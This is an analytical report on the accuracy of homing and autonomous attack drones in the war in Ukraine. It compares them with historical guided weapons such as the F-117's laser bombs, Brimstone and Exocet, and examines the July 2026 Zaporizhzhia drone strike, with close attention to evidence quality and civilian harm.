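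Reaching the target is an even bigger problem at long range. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites an estimate by RUSI, a British defence research institute, that when Ukrainian drones saturate or break through Russian air defences, about 10 percent of them reach their targets. Homing can't help the other 90 percent, but it could help the drones that arrive hit a fuel tank rather than the car park next to it.

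CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone is said to account for up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries. This is a share of successful strikes, not a hit rate, and the Lyutyi could have reached it with a very low hit rate if Ukraine launched enough of them. CSIS also reports that the drone's final approach was mainly manual, so the figure isn't evidence for homing.

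Ukraine has been attacking Russian supply trucks, depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes these "middle strikes" using information from Ukraine's Defence Ministry. An operator flies the drone to a chosen grid on the map, where onboard software takes over, recognises military equipment, marks a target and steers the drone into it. Ukraine reports a sharp increase in such strikes.

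Successful strikes can increase even if the hit rate falls. If Ukraine launched three times as many drones and each was slightly less likely to hit, successful strikes would still more than double. The ministry's description gives no hit rate and doesn't make clear whether an operator has to approve the truck that the software has marked. If not, these drones select their own targets, and their successes are not evidence about weapons that home in on targets a person has chosen.

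Russian soldiers have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the recognition software, which suggests they take these drones seriously. The stripes might do little once a drone's pilot has marked a vehicle, and could even make the vehicle easier to track.

### Reasons to doubt the high figures

Two months after CSIS published its hit rate of 70 to 80 percent, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years described it as still "raw" on front-line drones. The Institute for the Study of War, which reported the remark, added that the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets. The manufacturer said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, and that the difficulties were with quadcopters. The institute concluded in June 2025 that neither army was yet using AI drones at scale.

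Most homing quadcopters probably weren't hitting 70 to 80 percent of the time in the same spring that an experienced developer called them mediocre. But products differed, and the developer might have had a poor one. A stationary tank is also much easier to hit than a moving motorcycle. The high figures may come from good crews using good modules against suitable targets, while the developer may have been describing something closer to the average.

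The armies' purchases also cast doubt on the claim that The Fourth Law's module raised hit rates from 15 to 75 percent. The Ukrainian commander quoted by the institute said in 2025 that his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones. According to Jajcay, ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, which was about 500 dollars for a typical sortie. The module cost 50 to 100 dollars. If it had already been achieving the claimed improvement, paying several times more for a cable would have been a strange choice.

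But a cable has other advantages. The clear picture helps the pilot identify the target as well as hit it, and the drone can wait beside a road for hours. Ukraine was trying to buy far more AI guidance at the same time. These purchases suggest only that in 2025 commanders did not regard homing as a complete solution to jamming.

The doubts are about a year and a half old, a long time for this kind of software. The US Army's 15 hits in 17 flights under jamming in Lithuania, with Helsing's more expensive HX-2, show that homing can work very well in 2026. They don't show how well it worked on cheap Ukrainian quadcopters in early 2025, when CSIS collected its figures.

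Russia seems to have had an even worse start with the Lancet, its most prominent loitering munition. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* describes a February 2024 analysis by the journalist David Hambling. Since autumn 2023, videos from Lancet operators' screens had often shown a box around the target and the words "target locked". Hambling found neither in videos from the two weeks or so before his analysis, and concluded that Russia had introduced target locking too early and withdrawn it. The footage of a Lancet swerving from an armoured vehicle into debris had appeared a few weeks earlier.

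Three drone experts told Breaking Defense that this interpretation was plausible or probable. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist. The box might have disappeared because Russia changed the screen display or because someone began editing the videos. Even when the box was visible, viewers couldn't tell from a video whether the software was steering the Lancet or only highlighting the target for its operator. Two weeks is also a short period, and Russia decides which videos to publish.

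If Hambling was right, a large military put homing on one of its main weapons, used it in combat for several months and then decided that the weapon was better without it. That would be stronger evidence than a maker's complaint, because Russia had a strong reason to keep a feature that defeated jamming. It still wouldn't show that homing fails in general. By May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers had announced serial production of another drone, the Tyuvik, which homes in on targets chosen by its operators.

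### Drones that select their own targets

There is much less evidence about drones that choose what to attack. The best-known case is a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, which New Scientist made public in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who supplied the technology. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode in which they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

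Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed test in which ten drones reportedly killed two soldiers and hit a truck. If the report is accurate, three of the ten drones may have hit, one for each soldier and one for the truck. The number could also be two, if one drone killed both soldiers, or one, if the soldiers were in the truck. For three hits in ten, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is 7 to 65 percent, which includes nearly every estimate for drones flown by hand.

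Nobody saw what the other drones did. They may have crashed, run out of battery or hit something that the inspection missed. The people who sent the piloted drones also inferred the cause of death from what they found, in an area where many other weapons were in use. Kokhanovskyy's summary was that "everything it sees will be killed", but finding a couple of dead soldiers and a truck is not enough evidence for such a strong claim.

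The test also provides little evidence about the right-target rate. The victims were apparently Russian soldiers, but Kokhanovskyy doesn't describe the drones distinguishing soldiers from anyone else. If the area contained only Russian troops, the people who drew its boundaries had already made that distinction.

One academic took the test as a sign that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective, presumably because Ukraine didn't then use the drones widely. That is possible, but Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people. A military may stop using an effective weapon because its rules forbid it, so we can't tell how well the drones performed from the lack of wider use.

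Russia has probably launched many more drones of this kind. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports from May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that fly in small groups, select their own targets and need no approval for the final strike. This matches descriptions of the V2U. At that pace, Russia would have launched around a thousand in a month. That would be an excellent sample for estimating a hit rate, but nobody outside Russia knows how many of the drones hit anything.

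Investigators have had to work from wreckage instead. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a New York Times report that experts consider a strike in July 2026 the first in which a Russian drone killed people without a human in the loop. The strike would count as a miss in a table of hit rates, although it killed three civilians. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia when it hit a wall, and the debris killed them.

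These fragmentary reports don't allow a fair comparison with homing drones, because the two kinds of drone have flown in different places, against different targets and in very different numbers. The ten Ukrainian quadcopters also sent back no video from which anyone could count their hits.

What counts as a hit also depends on the kind of drone. A homing drone must strike the truck its pilot marked, whereas any vehicle struck by a drone that selects its own target can be counted as a hit. If one drone of each kind struck the same wrong truck, the homing drone's hit rate would fall while the other's rose.

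The number of hits on the right target per launch would be a fairer measure because it accounts for mistakes in choosing targets, whether made by the homing drone's pilot or by the other drone's software. A trial would need to test both kinds of drone in the same area, with the same jamming and mixture of military vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys, and with judges who knew in advance which were legitimate targets. It would also have to record what the drones hit when they missed the right target.

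## What earlier wars showed about guided and homing weapons

Air forces have kept records of guided weapons through several wars, and for the 1991 Gulf War an outside auditor checked many of the reported hits against other evidence. No comparable public study exists for the drones in Ukraine. The older records are an imperfect guide to homing drones because they mostly cover laser-guided bombs, which a crew controls for longer than a pilot controls a homing drone.

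To guide a laser-guided bomb, someone points a laser at the target, often from the aircraft that drops the bomb. A sensor in the bomb detects the reflected light, and the bomb steers toward the spot. A person has to keep the laser on the target until impact, and can move it away if a bus drives into view. Directive 3000.09 counts laser-guided munitions among those that an operator guides manually, so its rules don't cover them.

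The closest drone equivalent to a laser-guided bomb is an FPV drone whose pilot has a clear picture until impact. Laser-guided bombs therefore show how much guidance improves on no guidance, but they can't show whether a weapon does better or worse once its crew stops guiding it.

### Miss distances in Vietnam

American bombing was very inaccurate before guidance. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the bombs land, at 1,200 feet, or about 370 metres, for US bombers in 1943. Invention & Technology's *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw* gives a CEP of 750 feet for fighter-bombers in combat around 1965.

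The US Air Force first tried a laser-guided bomb in combat in 1968. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer*, almost half of the laser-guided bombs dropped in Southeast Asia hit their targets, and most of the others landed within 25 feet. doc.surf's *Laser guided bomb*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, has the most direct comparison, for the area around Hanoi and Haiphong:

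| | Direct hits | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided bombs, a few years earlier | 5.5% | 447 feet (136 metres) |
| Laser-guided bombs, 1972–73 | 48% | 23 feet (7 metres) |

The average miss shrank from 447 feet with unguided bombs to 23 feet with laser-guided ones, a factor of 19, but direct hits became only nine times as common. Under the standard formula, the unguided bombs' 5.5 percent hit rate implies targets about 240 feet across, which the laser-guided bombs should have hit almost every time. Crews may have aimed the laser-guided bombs at smaller targets, such as bridges, or the people counting hits may have become stricter. In either case, the ninefold gain understates how much guidance improved the chance of hitting a given target. A few wild misses could also have inflated the unguided average.

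Guidance greatly reduced miss distance and raised the hit rate. The two rows come from different years, with different crews and probably different aircraft, but those differences can hardly explain such a wide gap. The figures don't measure the right-target rate, and they are weak evidence about civilian harm because many of these bombs weighed 2,000 pounds.

### Recounting the F-117's hits

The US Congress's auditing agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), evaluated the air campaign against Iraq and published a declassified version of its report, *Operation Desert Storm*, in 1997. The report gives particular attention to the F-117, a stealth aircraft that attacked at night with laser-guided bombs. The Department of Defense had told Congress that F-117s dropped 2,040 bombs and that 1,634 of them hit, a rate of 80 percent. Lockheed, which built the aircraft, called this accuracy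 "unprecedented".

GAO reviewed the F-117 wing's own database, which listed 1,677 hits. For 535 of them, nearly a third, the supporting video was missing or other data there conflicted with the hit. In 96 cases the wing had no video and took the pilot's word, although in training it scored any bomb without video as a miss. The remarks beside the reported hits include "Hit on wrong bunker" and "One bomb no guide".

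The largest group of doubtful hits, 360 in all, had recorded miss distances, including one of 164.5 metres. In training, the wing treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error, but during the war it counted any bomb that had probably hurt the enemy as a hit. A bomb that missed its bunker in an ammunition depot and struck a neighbouring one counted as a hit, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how often bombs hit the object the crew had designated.

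GAO also looked at strikes in which no bomb fell. Of 2,271 planned strikes, 25 percent ended that way, mostly because of bad weather. Multiplying the hit rate by the chance of releasing a bomb gives the same kind of product as for drones that have to arrive before they can hit:

| Counted as an attempt | Counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every bomb dropped | Every hit the wing reported | 80% |
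| Every bomb dropped | Only hits without missing or conflicting evidence | About 55% |
| Every planned strike | Every hit the wing reported | 60% |
| Every planned strike | Only hits without missing or conflicting evidence | 41% |

The 55 percent figure is a worst case, and GAO accepted that some of the doubtful hits were probably real. Half of the 360 doubtful hits with a recorded miss distance landed within about five metres, close enough for a large bomb to wreck a radar. Counting those as hits would raise the figure to nearly 65 percent.

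The Department of Defense accepted that the recount corrected an exaggeration, but replied that two bombs in five on target was still a "quantum leap in bombing accuracy". That figure, 41 percent, understates the aircraft's accuracy because it includes strikes in which the pilot dropped nothing. Even by the strictest count, more than half of the bombs dropped hit their targets.

Lockheed said that 30 F-117s struck 37 high-value targets on the first night, but the wing's database shows hits on only 21 of them. About half of that night's reported bomb hits had the same kinds of gaps or contradictions.

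### "One target, one bomb"

Texas Instruments advertised its most advanced laser guidance kit with the slogan "one target, one bomb", and defence officials adopted the phrase. A former Air Force secretary said that hitting an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War and 300 in Vietnam, but took one laser-guided bomb from an F-117.

GAO picked 20 targets that each had a single aim point, such as a bunker or a bridge, and counted the bombs fitted with this kit that crews had dropped on them. Each target received at least two bombs. The average was four and the maximum was ten.

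The average of four bombs per target includes bombs dropped on targets that had already been hit, so it doesn't mean that only one in four hit. The Department of Defense pointed out that most of these targets were bridges or hardened structures that could survive a direct hit, and GAO agreed. Crews also kept bombing targets they had already destroyed. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker. Aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage, but nobody passed that information on properly in time.

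So the slogan was wrong mainly about destruction and damage assessment, and less about where the bombs landed. Twenty years later, crews still used more than one weapon per target. AIN's *Vital Role for British Airpower over Libya* (2011) reports that British forces attacked about 640 targets in Libya with more than 1,400 precision-guided weapons, or about 2.2 each. This ratio is a weak measure of accuracy, as are Ukrainian reports of "drones per target", because a tank that needs two hits uses two drones even if neither misses.

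### Guided against unguided in 1991

GAO found no consistent link between using guided weapons and destroying a target. Targets that the coalition fully destroyed had received an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions, while the others had received 9 and 54 tons. These averages are a poor test of accuracy because several kinds of bomb often fell on a target before anyone assessed the damage, and planners sent more bombs to targets that had survived.

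A small set of Navy attacks on 13 bridges avoids some of these problems. Crews brought down three spans with 34 laser-guided bombs, about 11 per span, and one span with 85 unguided bombs. But with only four fallen spans, a split at least this favourable to laser guidance would occur about 7 percent of the time even if both kinds of bomb were equally likely to bring down a span. The guided bombs also cost 3.5 times as much per fallen span, not counting the extra flights that unguided bombs can require.

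The evaluation annoyed supporters of the newer weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complained that an earlier summary had left the impression that precision weapons performed no better than older, cheaper ones. A critic quoted by The Spokesman-Review in 1997 objected that the more complex weapons had faced the toughest defences. That is a good objection to comparing weapons across the whole campaign, but not to the recount, which checked one aircraft's reported hits against its own records. GAO agreed that guided bombs suited small targets better and that crews needed fewer of them.

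GAO concluded that guided weapons were less likely to cause collateral damage, and that high-altitude attacks with unguided bombs were inappropriate in inhabited areas. It based these conclusions on judgement and didn't compare civilian casualties.

During the war, American aircraft also fired more than 5,000 Maverick missiles, most of which used a camera or heat sensor to home by themselves on a target the pilot had locked on to before launch. The A-10 attack aircraft fired about 4,800 of them, but GAO couldn't include the A-10 in its comparisons of effectiveness because many of the aircraft's strike records were unclear or contradictory. Air Force analysts credited A-10 pilots with one destroyed tank for every three they claimed, but they applied this discount because the reports were uncertain, so the ratio can't be used as a hit rate.

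Bombs that crews did not have to guide after release might have hit more often, but the evidence is weak. The Air Force argued that crews of non-stealthy aircraft were more likely to lose the laser spot while dodging enemy fire. On 49 targets that both aircraft attacked, crews of the non-stealthy F-111F reported hits in 85 percent of strikes and crews of the stealthy F-117 in 80 percent. These rates are not directly comparable, because an F-111F dropped about two bombs per strike and needed only one to hit. If each bomb's chance of hitting was independent, about 59 percent of the F-111F's bombs hit, compared with 76 percent of the F-117's. That difference would support the Air Force's argument, but the F-117's reports were unreliable enough to account for all of it.

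### Brimstone, with and without a person marking the target

The British Brimstone missile is the closest example of a single weapon used both ways. Its designers built it during the Cold War to attack armoured formations and gave it a radar that finds vehicles. According to CSIS, a pilot could designate a target for this first version before launch, or the missile could search a set area and attack a vehicle it found there. A version with an added laser sensor was deployed in the war in Afghanistan in 2008.

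| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who keeps the weapon on it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | Crew | Crew, until impact |
| Brimstone with laser | Crew | Crew, with the radar helping in some attacks |
| Brimstone with radar, target designated before launch | Crew | Missile |
| Brimstone with radar, searching an area | Missile | Missile |
| FPV drone with a lock | Pilot | Drone |

The original Brimstone missile was of little use in Afghanistan because, as FlightGlobal reports, its radar-only sensor was incompatible with the rules of engagement. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents look much the same on radar. The rules also required a person to watch the attack until impact.

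The first objection is about identifying the target. Designating the vehicle before launch would address much of it, provided the radar then stayed on that vehicle. The second is about giving up control after launch, and would also apply to a homing drone that has lost its link. The laser mode addressed both, so its adoption doesn't show which worried British commanders more.

Brimstone's laser mode is also partly automatic. Hawser writes in *Fire and Brimstone* that guidance switches from laser to radar near the target, so a person marks the vehicle and the missile homes in on it at the end. MBDA, the manufacturer, recommends in its *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) using laser guidance alone for stationary objects that radar sees poorly, and laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. In trials described in Airforce Technology's *Brimstone missile*, a later version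 combined the laser and radar tracks to attack targets moving at 70 miles an hour.

In Libya in 2011, British crews preferred the laser version in towns, where AIN credits it with three-foot accuracy. They hardly used the radar version until mid-September. Then, according to the British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, aircraft fired about two dozen missiles in one salvo at a large concentration of armoured vehicles near Sebha, and the radar guided each missile to a separate target. It was the first such salvo in combat.

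Even in this case, AIN reports that commanders had approved the site, a tank park, for attack, so the missiles weren't searching freely for targets. If the approval covered the particular vehicles there, they would probably count as a specific target group under the American directive, and the missiles only had to divide the vehicles among themselves. Choosing a tank park also removed most of the risk of confusing a pickup with a school bus.

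Published success rates for the laser version of Brimstone are around 98 percent. MBDA told FlightGlobal that the missile had a "mission success rate" of more than 98 percent in Afghanistan and Libya. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone UAV Launches a Success* gives 98 percent for more than 120 missiles fired in Libya. iiab.live's *Brimstone (missile)*, another copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes the head of the Royal Air Force, Stephen Dalton, saying that 98.3 to 98.7 percent of those fired in Libya "did exactly what we expected".

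If two missiles in 120 failed, the success rate was 98.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 94 to almost 100. The sample is large enough, but success isn't defined. If the crew marked the wrong pickup and the missile hit it, the missile worked as its maker expected, and the strike could be counted as a success. After the Gulf War, the Department of Defense also reported a 98 percent success rate for Tomahawk cruise missiles, but GAO found that the figure covered launches and didn't reflect how often the missiles hit. The Ministry of Defence was more cautious about Brimstone, putting accuracy and reliability each "well above 90 percent". If each was 95 percent and they were independent, about 90 percent of missiles would have worked and hit.

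Brimstone's makers and users have an interest in reporting favorable numbers, and no auditor has published a recount. Still, a rate far below 90 percent would be hard to reconcile with all these statements.

For the radar salvo, the government reported seven or eight vehicles on fire, about a third of the number of missiles. It expected the final count to be higher, since a small warhead can wreck a vehicle without setting it alight. That third can't fairly be compared with the 98 percent figure, which counts missiles that worked as intended rather than visible fires after a salvo. Brimstone shows that one military wanted a person involved for longer when civilians were nearby, but not that either mode hits more often.

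### From expensive missiles to cheap drones

The biggest difference between the guided bombs of 1991 and homing drones is price. In 1991 the average laser-guided bomb cost more than 30,000 dollars and the average unguided one 649, so a guided bomb had to be about 47 times as likely to hit before it saved money on bombs alone. A homing module that adds 50 to 100 dollars to a 500-dollar drone pays for itself if the hit rate rises by a fifth, for example from 43 to 52 percent.

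High prices also limited how militaries used the weapons. Some pilots told GAO that they had orders to save guided weapons for tanks, armoured carriers and artillery, and not to use them on trucks. Armies don't have to ration 600-dollar homing drones this way. They can afford to send them after single trucks and motorcycles, which are easier than tanks to confuse with civilian vehicles.

The sensors fail in different ways. A laser-guided bomb homes in on a spot of light that nothing else in the scene resembles, so it can't switch to a similar truck nearby, as a camera tracker can. Cloud, smoke and dust block the laser, and weather alone stopped 18 percent of the F-117's planned strikes. Smoke also hinders cameras, but unlike Brimstone's radar, a camera lets the pilot recognize a school bus, as long as the link works.

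The older hit rates also come from much easier electronic conditions. GAO reports that Iraq used few, if any, electronic countermeasures, and that the coalition had nearly six months to train and prepare. Laser-guided bombs need no radio link to their crew that an enemy could jam. Drones in Ukraine face heavy jamming, so neither the F-117's 55 to 80 percent nor Brimstone's 98 percent is a sensible forecast of their hit rate.

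Crews' training and experience, which a homing module doesn't supply, probably affected the right-target rate as well as the hit rate. AIN reports that British officers credited years of training and combat experience with keeping collateral damage low in Libya. Crews who doubted whether a target met the rules could consult the operations centre in real time. When Typhoon pilots' bombing qualifications had lapsed, commanders paired them with experienced Tornado crews, who sometimes kept the laser on the target for them.

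Some of the hazards of releasing a weapon that can't be called back are the same whether it is cheap or expensive. Britain called off one attack in Tripoli just before aircraft released their Storm Shadow cruise missiles, because commanders saw on live television that the Libyan government had brought foreign journalists to the site. Storm Shadow flies up to 150 miles and can't receive commands after release, so the same broadcast a few minutes later would have come too late. A drone that homes in on its target only in the last seconds of flight leaves less time for the situation there to change.

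GAO's recount of F-117 hits is perhaps the most useful precedent for Ukraine. The F-117 carried a camera that recorded most of its attacks, and its wing reviewed the tapes after each night's strikes. Even so, GAO lowered the official hit rate from 80 percent to somewhere between 55 and 80 percent. Crews of homing drones in Ukraine often don't even have video of their attacks. If their reported hit rate of 70 to 80 percent fell by the same proportion as the F-117's did in GAO's worst case, it would be about 48 to 55 percent.

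## Strikes in which a homing weapon hit something else

Investigators can work out what went wrong in a failed strike if they know what people designated, what the weapon could sense and what it hit. Hit rates don't provide that explanation, and few strikes are documented in enough detail to provide it. Most of the older cases that are involve ships and soldiers whose own side wanted to know how they were lost.

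### Four missile strikes

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet missile at a radar contact in the British fleet, which the crews hoped was an aircraft carrier. An Exocet locks on after launch, and its small radar can't distinguish a carrier from a cargo ship of similar size. British warships fired chaff, clouds of reflective strips that look like a ship on radar. By the usual account, the chaff drew the missiles away from the frigate Ambuscade, and they then homed in on Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that had no chaff of its own. The strike killed twelve people.

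By the British account, three of the five air-launched Exocets that Argentina fired in the war hit a ship, a hit rate of 60 percent. That simple tally includes the two that hit Atlantic Conveyor, because their homing worked well enough to hit a ship. Counting those two as misses lowers the rate to 20 percent.

The mistake may even have helped Argentina. Atlantic Conveyor was carrying military helicopters and supplies, which made it a lawful target, and three of the four Chinooks meant to move British troops across the islands burned with it. But a decoy that protects the ship that fires it may endanger whatever lies beyond. In a shipping lane full of neutral tankers, a missile diverted in the same way could have killed civilians.

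In December 1988 the Indian merchant ship Jag Vivek sailed into an American missile range off Hawaii, apparently without having received the warning to stay away. A US Navy aircraft fired a Harpoon, another radar-homing missile, at a practice target. The missile, which carried only a dummy warhead, locked on to Jag Vivek instead and killed a crew member.

The Navy crew had designated the right target, and nobody was trying to deceive the missile. But a merchant ship was also in the missile's acquisition basket, the area its sensor could search. This happened on a closed range, which is about the easiest place to keep other ships out of that area, so relying on procedure to do so may be riskier in busier waters.

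On 29 January 1991, during the battle of Khafji in the Gulf War, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired a Maverick missile at Iraqi armour. The Maverick locks on before launch to a target the pilot has picked. This one hit a US Marine vehicle and killed seven Marines. American investigators concluded that the missile had probably malfunctioned.

Four weeks later, A-10 pilots fired Mavericks at two British armoured vehicles that they believed were Iraqi, killing nine soldiers. These missiles hit the vehicles the pilots had designated, so their miss distance and hit rate were excellent even though both targets were wrong.

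Because both attacks ended with a Maverick missile destroying a friendly vehicle, investigators could tell whether the missile or the pilot had erred only by establishing what the pilot had designated as the target. For a drone that nobody is flying, the equivalent evidence is what its operators programmed before launch.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is a harder case, because it is unclear to what extent its operators had chosen the target. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reports the regional governor's statement that day that a drone had struck the grounds of a petrol station in the afternoon and damaged nearby cars. At that point he counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

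On 24 August, The New York Times published a much fuller account. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that article, it relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from this drone and others. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Many other outlets have since reported the story, but they mostly retell the Times article, so their agreement adds little evidence.

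Operators reportedly directed the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to find something to hit on the final stretch. According to The Insider, the system had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall before reaching its target and scattered shrapnel.

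The governor had said the explosion happened on the station's grounds. The wall may have stood at the edge of the grounds, or more than one drone may have exploded. Meduza reports that the fatal drone was flying in a group of about six, and that some drones in the attack exploded while others failed to detonate.

Whichever it was, the final approach failed, apparently because the drone couldn't fly around an obstacle. A pilot with a clear picture might have managed that. Nobody has suggested that the software mistook a person or a car for a propane tank.

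### What the wreckage can tell investigators

The evidence that the drones were autonomous is fairly good, but much of it doesn't help establish who selected the target. There are three possibilities. A pilot could have marked the target by video during the flight. People could have chosen the petrol station beforehand and left the software to choose the aim point, such as a tank. Or people could have sent the drone into an area and left it to select any object of a suitable kind.

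| Finding | Pilot marked the target in flight | People chose the station, software the aim point | Software selected the target in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signals | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| Small Nvidia computer on board | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Stored images of the terrain | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Code showing the kinds of objects to attack | Fits, as an aid to the pilot | Fits | Fits |
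| Operators programmed a particular station | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |

The missing antenna is the strongest evidence that no pilot was steering these drones. It isn't conclusive alone, because a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable doesn't need an antenna either. But in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, says that the drones, a cheap model called the Molniya, have no control channel of any kind. Kohanets's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* reports Beskrestnov's earlier finding that some Molniyas had automatic lock-on and guidance, so the model's name doesn't show which kind of weapon a particular drone is.

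The computer is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. It is a Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. That is the only part of the technical case that The Insider reports being confirmed by anyone other than Ukraine's experts and the newspaper. But the same module could run a tracker that follows an object a pilot has marked. Ukrainian military intelligence says it has also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile.

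The code is much more informative. Ukrainian officials say the module was unencrypted, so experts could see the stored terrain and the kinds of objects the software had been trained to attack. A weapon meant only to crash into a fixed place, such as the petrol station, could follow the terrain images there and wouldn't need to recognise propane tanks.

Even so, the code shows what the software can do, which may not be what it did in the last seconds of this flight. The Insider writes that the drone selected a target on its own before it exploded, but doesn't explain how investigators know this. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the Times article. Times reporters saw and photographed two other drones that were largely intact. Most of the rest depends on specialists from a country at war with Russia, who had good access to the evidence but also an interest in warning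 the world about Russian weapons.

### A chosen place or a chosen target

If operators programmed the drone to attack this petrol station and its software looked for a tank only after the drone arrived, people selected the target. The software then picked out one part of it, roughly as a homing drone's tracker settles on one part of a truck, except that the parts of a petrol station are further apart and people stand between them. Under the American directive, the drone would arguably be semi-autonomous, even though it had no link to an operator.

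If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way to the petrol station, the station only marked the end of a search area. In that case, the software would have been selecting targets, and the drone would be autonomous under the directive.

The day after the strike, Beskrestnov told NV that such drones fly along a route to a designated point, then find the required target. That is consistent with a person having chosen the petrol station, though the "point" could also be the middle of a search area. But in September he said, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), that operators don't need to give the drone a specific target and could send it in some direction to attack the first warehouse it detects.

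A drone used as in the warehouse example selects its own target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U, which Beskrestnov considers very similar, does too. But neither the warehouse example nor the V2U shows what the operators set this drone to do on 6 July.

Investigators who have the code could settle the question by checking whether the software ignored tanks outside the programmed site, and what it did if the drone reached the site and found none. The drone would still be attacking a place that people had chosen if it then crashed into the middle of the petrol station, but not if it flew on to look for another tank.

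On the published evidence, this strike is better described as one in which people chose the place and the drone chose the aim point. According to all the accounts, people programmed the drone to go to a particular station, and a station has few propane tanks to choose from. The UN's working definition might still cover the drone, because the chair interprets it according to what a weapon can do. If the same software lets the drone attack the first warehouse it detects, the drone may meet the definition even though people sent it to a particular station on 6 July.

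Some retellings omit the operators' role. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, published in The Moscow Times, that the drone "determined targets on its own". OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to accounts in the Times investigation, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall before reaching it. Anyone using the entry to count machine errors would record a mistake in choosing between civilian and military sites, a choice the software apparently never had to make.

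### The people had already chosen a petrol station

Russia was attacking petrol stations before this strike on a scale that makes an accident unlikely. *Russia attacks retail fuel stations in Ukraine, killing one, official says* (Aaj News, 1 July 2026) reports that authorities in four frontline regions, including Zaporizhzhia, described nearly daily attacks. Five stations in the Dnipropetrovsk region had been hit overnight, and a woman had died. The governor of Sumy counted 13 attacks on petrol stations in his region in June and said Russia wanted to disrupt logistics and the supply of fuel to communities (*Russian attacks kill 6, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day*, Kyiv Independent, 2026).

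A petrol station that serves ordinary drivers is a civilian site. It could become a lawful target if it made an effective contribution to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles. An attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to the people at the pumps. None of the accounts of this strike mentions soldiers or military vehicles at the station.

Better guidance would not have corrected the choice of target. If the drone had flown around the building and hit a propane tank, with cars and families nearby, it might well have killed more people. The miss distance would have been smaller and the strike would have counted as a hit, but the right-target rate would still have been zero unless the station was a lawful target.

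A pilot watching the video could have seen the boy and turned the drone away, but this drone had no link, so nobody had that last chance to stop the attack. It's doubtful that a pilot would have turned away, though. Meduza reports that Russia launched these drones at the city in waves, and people who send waves of drones at petrol stations in the afternoon must expect to find customers there.

### Sorting the failures

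The causes differ in how a military would record them and in what might prevent them.

| Failure | Examples | How a simple hit rate would count it | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on the wrong object | Jag Vivek | As a miss, if someone checks which object it was | Fewer similar objects in view; a more discriminating sensor |
| Decoy | Atlantic Conveyor | As a hit, if any ship counts | A sensor that can tell the decoy from the target |
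| Malfunction or failed approach | Khafji; the collision in Zaporizhzhia | As a miss | A more reliable weapon |
| Wrong human choice | The British vehicles in 1991; the choice of a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | As a hit, if the weapon arrives | Better identification, or different orders |

Zaporizhzhia appears twice because two things went wrong there, a technical problem and a wrong human choice. The strikes on the Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan also resulted from wrong human choices, as did the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, if press reports of outdated intelligence are right. The A-10 pilots chose wrongly because they misidentified the vehicles, but whoever programmed the drone apparently knew it was heading for a petrol station.

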